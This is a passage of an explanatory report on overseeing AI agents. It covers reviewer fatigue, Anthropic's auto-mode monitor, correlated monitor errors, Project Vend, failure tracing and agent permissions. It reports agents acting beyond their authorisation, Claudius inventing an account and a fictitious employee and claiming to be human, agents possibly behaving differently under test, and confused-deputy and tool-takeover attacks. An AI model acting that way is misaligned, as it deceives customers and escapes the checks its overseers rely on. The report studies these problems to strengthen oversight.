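Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes people caught. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On the most complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

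Later figures are less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

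Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most such requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. These limitations do not make it likely that ordinary users catch most dangerous commands.

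### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a reviewer's first decision of the day. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention after many requests, so it should get worse as the day goes on. The drop in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can hardly explain why even the testers who saw the command early approved it about 83% of the time.

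Data from ordinary work are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

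Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. But the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The study didn't measure the code's quality directly, so it can't distinguish habituation from justified trust in the agents.

Tired users may also turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people preferred to answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even an alert person can't answer such a request properly, so those mistakes can be explained without fatigue or bias.

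*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that using agents for a long time erodes the skills people need to supervise them. Its evidence comes mainly from other kinds of automation, other uses of AI and people's own reports. The effect is plausible for agents too, but none of these studies followed the same reviewers long enough to measure it.

### Why asking about everything can backfire

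An agent escalates a decision by pausing or flagging it so that a person can decide. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled escalation when that person's attention can run out. Without that limit, escalating every decision looks like the safest policy.

In this model, software gives every action a risk score, escalates those at or above a threshold and allows the rest. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 50, reliability at review number *n* is

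1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 50), for *n* between 50 and 90

The reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th review, 50% at the 75th, and 20% from the 90th onwards. If the threshold for asking the reviewer is too high, the software allows dangerous actions without review. If it is too low, harmless requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files.

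| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the software escalates everything at a capacity of 50, a rough calculation gives a miss rate of 36%, close to the simulated 39%. It assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly, so the reviewer misses none of them in the first 50 reviews, about 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 35.

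These results come from a simulation, not measurements of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the result follows from it. The curve has fresh reviewers catching every dangerous action, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Turan also labelled all 125 actions alone and chose many hard cases. Two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, a far higher share than the wholesaler's manager would see. The labels are also debatable. When language models labelled the same actions in the role of different reviewers, a cautious one called 45 of them safe and a pragmatic one 87.

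The model therefore doesn't show that a company should escalate 72% of its agents' actions. But it accounts for reviewer fatigue, which Horvitz's rule for when to ask leaves out. If reviewers tire, each question also makes their later answers less reliable, so an agent should need a better reason to ask.

### Several agents with questions for one manager

An agent can sometimes avoid asking a question by finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues included this option in their model of purchasing agents that share one manager. Suppose an agent must choose a supplier but doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period it can search old orders for the date or get on with other work. It can also send the manager a question, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The manager is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The goal is to minimise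 the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

Searching becomes less worthwhile after each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the date is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. The chances fall because each failure makes it more likely that the date isn't there.

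Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer always gives the best order for a manager to answer questions. Three of the wholesaler's agents can illustrate their counterexample. The manager can answer one question per period, and searches and questions cost a few pence each.

| Agent | Cost of delay per period | Chance of finding the answer in one search |
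|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | £4.00 | 75% |
| Pricing | £1.00 | 10% |
| Customer service | £0.50 | None |

If only the purchasing and pricing agents have questions, the manager should answer the purchasing agent first. The expected total cost is then £6.10, compared with about £6.14 in the other order. If the customer-service agent has a question too, the manager should start with the pricing agent, for an expected cost of £7.36 instead of £7.65. The purchasing agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the manager free to help the customer-service agent in the next period. The purchasing and pricing questions are the same in both cases, so a score calculated for each question separately can't produce both orders.

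Calculating the best plan for many agents takes too long because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a pairwise policy, which calculates exact costs only for single agents and pairs.

Two of the wholesaler's agents cannot continue until they get an answer. The purchasing agent needs the manager's approval for a new supplier, and each period of delay costs £4. The pricing agent needs to know whether last year's discount for a hotel still applies, and each period of delay costs £1. The manager is free in half of all periods, so an answer takes two periods on average. For simplicity, asking and answering cost nothing.

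If each agent had its own manager, the purchasing agent's delay would cost £8 and the pricing agent's £2, or £10 in total. With one manager, whichever agent is answered second waits four periods on average. Answering the purchasing agent first costs £8 + £4 = £12, while answering the pricing agent first costs £2 + £16 = £18. The purchasing agent should therefore go first, and sharing the manager adds £12 − £10 = £2 to the cost for this pair.

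This price can change what an agent should do. Suppose the manager is busy in the current period, and the pricing agent could search old e-mails for £1, with a 40% chance of settling the matter. If it were the only agent, a successful search would save two periods of waiting. The search would be worth 0.4 × £2 = £0.80, less than it costs, so the agent should wait. If the agent were behind the purchasing agent, a successful search would save four periods. The search would then be worth 0.4 × £4 = £1.60, so the agent should make it.

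With four agents, the policy estimates the future cost of each possible next step by adding one term for each agent and one for each of the six pairs of agents. It then chooses the step with the lowest estimate. The estimate is exact when no more than two agents still lack an answer, and approximate otherwise.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and at most 1.87% more. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

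The pairwise prices account for little of these savings. A simpler version that weighed searching against asking but ignored the other agents came within 1.2% of the best plan on average, so a company with four agents could use it and lose very little. The prices matter more as agents are added. In larger simulations, using them saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out procurement tasks under the different policies, with a script playing the manager and always giving the right answer. The model made all 640 supplier choices correctly. When the manager was rarely free and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the simpler version, though the savings varied widely across only ten cases.

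The model's main weakness is its assumption that the manager never makes a mistake or tires. If answers get worse as questions add up, avoiding a question is worth more than its pairwise price. To use the policy, the wholesaler would also have to estimate from its own logs how often searches succeed and how often the manager is free.

### Whether people should review less

If people approve nearly everything, a company may be tempted to ask them less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Microsoft's moderate version of this argument, in which agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. The argument for asking less often is strong for obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked 89% of the commands in its experiment, most of which the testers had approved.

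Asking people less often does not by itself make them good reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, even if reviewers had been as attentive as they were early in the session, they would have caught only 17% of dangerous commands, up from about 5%.

Turan's model assumes a single reviewer who never recovers, so it doesn't imply that people should review less. If a company divided the 125 actions among three people with a capacity of 50 each, nobody would review more than 42, and the model would predict that they miss nothing even if the software escalates everything. Real reviewers would do worse, but the harm in the model comes from one person's workload, which a company can reduce without letting agents do more unchecked.

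*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends redesigning the job around the reviewer. Agents would finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, so the reviewer can judge related actions together. Companies would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, stop using targets that reward fast approvals, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approving the work. Research on other jobs supports most of these ideas, but nobody has tested them all together on people supervising agents.

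In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people decide on requests from agents, each using one of four approval screens. Half the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied detailed invoice rows into a file and asked to send it to the auditor. The request looked harmless because both the tool and the recipient were permitted.

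| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

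Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop when the screen also summarised the consequence could be due to chance. The two most informative screens demanded more effort and took at least twice as long as the simplest. Participants made only 12 decisions each after two practice rounds, so the experiment can't show whether a manager would still read the summary at the 200th request.

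Other redesigns have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their accuracy. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that a split screen showing an agent's plan beside its actions divided people's attention. They focused so much on interpreting the agent that they could overlook manipulative features of the websites it was using.

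The wholesaler would probably do best to cut routine approvals and spend the time on fewer, more careful reviews. If the operations manager has two hours a day for reviews, they can make about 220 decisions at 33 seconds each or 12 at ten minutes each. In 33 seconds, the manager can see that an order is unusually large, but probably can't compare it with the customer's e-mail and the delivery terms. Fixed spending limits and automated checks could handle most small orders. The manager would still approve large or irreversible ones and check a few others at random.

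Reviewers also need to find out what they missed. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks went further. Practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of a single reminder may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though those 11 cases involved just six people.

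*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors among the work to be reviewed to provide regular feedback. The wholesaler could add an invented order for cups that don't fit a customer's dispensers and have its software stop the order from reaching a supplier. Such tests are workplace surveillance, so the manager should know about them, and the company shouldn't use the results to judge the manager's performance. If the manager catches eight of ten planted errors in the morning and three of ten in the afternoon, the company has a rough first estimate of its own fatigue curve and a good reason to move important reviews to the morning.

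## Software that monitors agents and traces failures

A monitor is software, often a language model, that checks agents' actions and raises alerts. It can check the many actions that managers have no time to read. Some monitors check each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. Others check the record of a whole run afterwards.

### What a monitor receives and does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that now replaces most permission requests in the company's coding agent. The monitor doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later. For everything else, it receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and rules about what to block.

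The monitor doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it, or the results from the agent's tools, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. So it can't always tell where a detail came from. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent cancelled order 4417, such a monitor couldn't tell whether the agent had found that number in the database or made it up.

The monitor first gives a one-word verdict on an action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the monitor examines the action again and reasons about it at length.

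| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The second comes from 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A monitor could make the same mistake if a manager told the purchasing agent to "sort out the late delivery" and the agent ended the supplier's contract.

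When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. If every false alarm ended the run, long tasks would often fail. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per harmless action, a run with 200 such actions has about a 55% chance of at least one, assuming the alarms are independent.

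Hand-offs need their own checks because a worker receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks a task when the orchestrator assigns it, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. When the results come back, it checks the worker's full list of actions.

A monitor can also grade a whole session after it ends. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Grading a whole session can reveal harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking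 actions, but only after the harm has occurred.

Some monitors also read the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic considers this complementary to checking actions, since reasoning can reveal a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking action, and an action can be harmful even when the reasoning looks innocent. Reasoning is less informative when an agent leaves out what influenced its decision. A monitor's miss rate in tests may also not apply to live work if the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

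An alert also does little good if the underlying error remains. If a monitor blocks an order for the wrong cups but the purchasing agent still operates on the assumption that they fit, the agent may buy them elsewhere. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action without correcting the false assumption behind the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any repairs that worked.

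### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 real alerts
- 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. Checking all of them would take about 84 hours a day at 5 minutes each, and a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. This base-rate problem arises because harmful actions are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise 900 real alerts and 990 false ones.

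If only 10 actions were harmful, a monitor with the error rates of Claude Code's would raise about 400 false alerts and 8 real ones, so about one alert in 49 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000.

A company can reduce the work by sending people only the alerts about expensive or irreversible actions. It can also score whole runs instead of single actions. If the 100,000 actions are split evenly across 1,000 runs, and the 10 harmful actions are all in different runs, a monitor with the same error rates would raise 9 real alerts and about 10 false ones. The error rates would probably be worse, because a single bad action is easier to overlook in a long record.

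### Why a second monitor adds less than expected

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But some harmful actions may be hard for both to recognise. If each monitor misses a share *m* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that both monitors miss the same actions. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions (*m* = 0.2) and the correlation is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 harmful actions, the second monitor reduces the number missed from 20 to 12, compared with 4 if the misses were independent. It also adds false alarms. If either monitor can raise an alert and their false alarms are independent, the 1,000 false alerts become nearly 2,000.

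Correlations of this size are realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The predicted accuracy for independent votes was about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items.

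People also disagree on many of those items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, and none of the tasks involved dangerous actions. But the problem also appears in a more factual field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Comparing verdicts doesn't reliably expose such errors, because a shared error that is internally consistent leaves no contradiction to find (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

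A person may not be an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the monitor allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Monitors built on the agents' own model

Companies often prefer one model and may use it for both the agents and their monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect of sharing a model family, but it tested only small models on rough numerical estimates. In its main test, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared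 with 0.6 for answers from different models. If monitors' misses were correlated to the same degree and one monitor missed 20% of failures, adding a second copy of it would reduce misses to only about 18%, while adding a monitor built on a different model would reduce them to about 14%.

A model may also overrate its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own actions, either in the conversation where they had just taken them or in a fresh one. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one coding test, a model ranked a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% when it rated the program in the same response that produced it. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve unsafe code.

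Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. Running the monitor in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy remedy, though it can't supply information that the model lacks. If the purchasing agent's model wrongly identifies a type of cup as fitting the hotel's dispensers, a monitor using the same model may well make the same mistake. Companies can also overlook the bias if they test a monitor only on stored examples from other models, because the bias is strongest when a model evaluates actions it has just taken.

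### Project Vend and its manager agent

Project Vend put a manager agent in charge of another agent in a real business. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the goods, set the prices, answered customers on Slack and asked Andon Labs' staff to restock the shelves.

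Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

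At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not determine what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, in which Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got customer records, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold printed clothing and other custom goods. A third, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

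After Cash's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. The fall in discounts doesn't prove that the shop became less generous overall, because a 10% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $20.

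Cash also failed to catch mistakes that Claudius made for lack of knowledge. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. On some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

The shop nevertheless became profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic suggests the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. It gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It also credits better tools and instructions, and the clear division of work between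 Claudius and Clothius. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes because so many happened during the same months.

Anthropic attributes Cash's weakness partly to the model it shared with Claudius, which gave both agents many of the same blind spots. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, but the project didn't test a manager running on a different model. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents too eager to please, and another developer's model might have the same weakness. A fixed rule against selling below cost would probably protect the wholesaler better than a manager agent that can grant exceptions.

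### Following a failure from agent to agent

When a failure gets through, somebody has to search the agents' stored traces to find where it began. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines a minimal trace that records each step's number, agent, input and output. If several agents work on a task, their traces also need links from each step to the one that caused it and a shared task identifier that lets a manager collect all the steps.

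Suppose the hotel complains that 30 of its 80 cases of cups don't fit its dispensers. The manager searches for the order's identifier and finds four steps.

| Step | Agent | Caused by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer service | Hotel's e-mail | 80 cases that fit the dispensers | Passes on the whole request |
| 2 | Stock | Step 1 | 80 cases that fit the dispensers | Reserves 50; requests 30 more |
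| 3 | Purchasing | Step 2 | 30 cases | Buys 30 cases |
| 4 | Customer service | Step 3 | 30 cases bought | Tells the hotel that the order is complete |

The purchasing agent's trace alone shows a correct purchase. Following the links back from step 4 shows that the condition about the dispensers was in step 2's input but missing from its output.

Proactive agents are harder to trace because an agent that starts work by itself has no earlier request to copy an identifier from, so its trace has to record the trigger instead. If a pricing agent cuts a price because a stock agent entered a wrong count, the database is the only connection between them. The trace should therefore record which version of the stock record the pricing agent read, and the database should record which step wrote that version.

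A manager can test a suspected cause by replaying the task. The manager restarts it from a copy saved at step 2, adds the missing condition and lets the later agents continue with simulated tools, so that they don't place a second real order. If the agents now buy the right cups, the omission was probably the cause. A language model may respond differently each time, so a reliable test needs several replays with the correction and several without it.

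Restarting without a correction often reproduces the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, which the restored agents would have followed again.

### How well software finds the responsible step

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provided the starting point with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

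Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same errors. The models were best at identifying the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but even then they were right only 14.2% of the time. A model that reads the whole log can compare agents, but it easily misses a single step when the log is long.

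As of late 2026, the most accurate method for finding the exact step that caused a failure is EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and maps which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these it selects at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. This avoids the heavy computation that replay requires, but it doesn't test whether the corrections would have worked.

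The table shows results obtained without access to the task's correct answer. The first two columns cover the 58 runs of Magentic-One, which people designed, and the last two cover 126 runs of agent teams that software assembled.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
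| One step at a time (2025) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Progress since 2025 is substantial, but EMFA's lead over the next-best method of 2026 is small. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA found the correct step in two more runs out of 58, a difference of 3.45 percentage points. Another method, CHIEF, was slightly better at finding the responsible agent in the generated teams (68.8%). EMFA's results also depend on GPT-4o, an old model. Three newer models with downloadable weights did worse with the same method, and Liao and colleagues did not test the leading models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

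Tracing a failure is difficult partly because experts can reasonably define the responsible step in different ways. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the stock agent's omission caused the hotel's problem. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had an explicit duty to catch the mistake. If the purchasing agent had to compare every order with the customer's e-mail, the decisive failure would be step 3. A company can use the first definition to find where errors enter and the second to find which safeguard failed.

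Zhang and colleagues found their methods more useful for spotting patterns than for explaining single failures. Across the Magentic-One runs, every method correctly identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often, the web browser. But even when the model provider's filter had stopped the orchestrator, the experts had usually blamed a worker, most often that same agent. A company that relied on such a pattern might spend weeks improving the wrong agent. Automated attribution can suggest where a manager should start reading, but a person should confirm the cause before the company changes an agent's instructions.

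## Permissions, records and responsibility for a company's agents

A manager can't trace a wrong order through agents that the company doesn't know it has. To oversee its agents, a company has to know which ones it has, who is responsible for each, what each may read, change and spend, and how to stop it. An agent register lists this information.

### A register entry for the purchasing agent

The entry for the wholesaler's purchasing agent might look like this. The details are invented.

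| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Purchasing agent 1, with its own login |
| Owner | Operations manager; finance manager as deputy |
| Purpose | Buy the goods that the stock agent requests |
| May read | Stock database, open orders, suppliers' e-mails |
| May change | Purchase orders and the "on order" figures |
| May spend | £5,000 per order, £15,000 per day, £30,000 per week |
| May buy from | 12 listed suppliers |
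| May not | Edit the supplier list, pay invoices, start other agents, or change its own permissions or logs |
| Expires | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| How to stop it | Owner or deputy revokes the login; a clerk checks orders already sent |

The £5,000 limit per order doesn't limit total spending. An agent that placed 40 orders at the limit in a day would spend £200,000, and it could also split a £6,000 purchase into two orders below the limit. With the daily cap alone, an agent that went wrong on Friday could spend up to £45,000 by the end of Sunday. The weekly cap reduces that to £30,000, though it may also block legitimate purchases in a busy week before Christmas.

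The ordering software should enforce these limits, because an agent can misread or ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions. The supplier list protects the company only if the agent can't add names to it.

If an agent's access has an expiry date, a forgotten agent loses its access instead of keeping it for years. However, a useful agent may also stop over a weekend because its owner is on holiday, so the software should remind both the owner and the deputy well beforehand.

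Shutting down an agent may not stop everything it started. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that an orchestrator can shut down while the agents it started keep running with nobody in charge. They suggest that those agents should shut down automatically with it, and that each should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. The wholesaler avoids this problem by not letting the purchasing agent start others. But revoking the agent's login won't cancel orders that suppliers have already received, so somebody still has to phone them.

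### Agents that nobody has listed

A register compiled by asking departments about their agents will miss any that nobody mentions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) advises companies to compare the register regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent that isn't on it. The directorate issued this guidance jointly with the US cyber security agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

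This works only if each agent has its own identity. An agent that logs in with a clerk's password looks like the clerk to the access-control software and to anyone who later reads the records. The wholesaler could look for such agents by checking its bills from model providers, or by checking whether clerks' accounts are updating the stock database at three in the morning.

Directors also have a legal reason to look for unapproved agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about their company, so harm from an unapproved agent can be something they ought to have known about even if they didn't. The argument draws mainly on Australian, British and US law, and courts have had few chances to test it in cases involving agents.

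### How safe permissions combine badly

A company can be at risk even if every permission in its register is sensible by itself. At the wholesaler, the customer-service agent may accept orders by e-mail but can't buy anything. The stock agent may reserve goods and request more when they run low but can't spend money. The purchasing agent may spend money, but only on the stock agent's requests and with listed suppliers.

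Suppose a dishonest supplier on the list has a warehouse full of unsold paper plates. It poses as a new restaurant and e-mails an order for 300 cases, to be paid for on delivery. The customer-service agent accepts the order, the stock agent reserves the plates and requests replacements, and the purchasing agent buys £4,800 worth from the supplier. The supplier then cancels the fake order. It has caused the wholesaler to spend the money without any agent exceeding its limits.

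In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone who lacks a permission gets a trusted agent to use its own permission for them. Reid and colleagues point out that language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a more damaging example from procurement. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

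To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task and checking permission again before every sensitive action. The purchasing agent's software could look up the customer behind each request, and send the request to a person if the customer is new and the purchase exceeds £1,000. That would stop the trick with the plates, but also delay every genuine restaurant's first large order. Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance, so the company should also test its agents together on invented orders like this one before letting them spend real money.

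### What the company surveys measured

The most widely reported figure on agents exceeding their permissions comes from a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), in which 65% of respondents said that an agent had acted beyond its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EMA did the survey for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. According to Cequence, the 202 respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents.

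TechInformed describes these incidents as an agent acting "outside its intended scope or authorized access". For more than half of the 65% of respondents who reported one, it was a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm. The rest, 29% of all respondents, reported a measurable effect on the organisation, which could be exposed data, disruption, financial consequences or reputational damage, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

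The 65% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. An organisation counts once whether it has had one such incident or a thousand. Suppose a company's agents make 500,000 decisions a year, each with the same small, independent chance of going out of scope. If that chance is about 1 in 480,000, the company has a 65% chance of at least one incident in the year. With 40,000 decisions a year, the same 65% would require a chance of about 1 in 38,000 per decision. The survey result is consistent with either rate, and with much higher ones.

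The figure also depends on what people notice. A company with good records will find more incidents than one that doesn't know which agents it has. Respondents may also disagree about whether an agent exceeded its scope, since an agent with vague instructions can do almost anything without clearly going beyond them.

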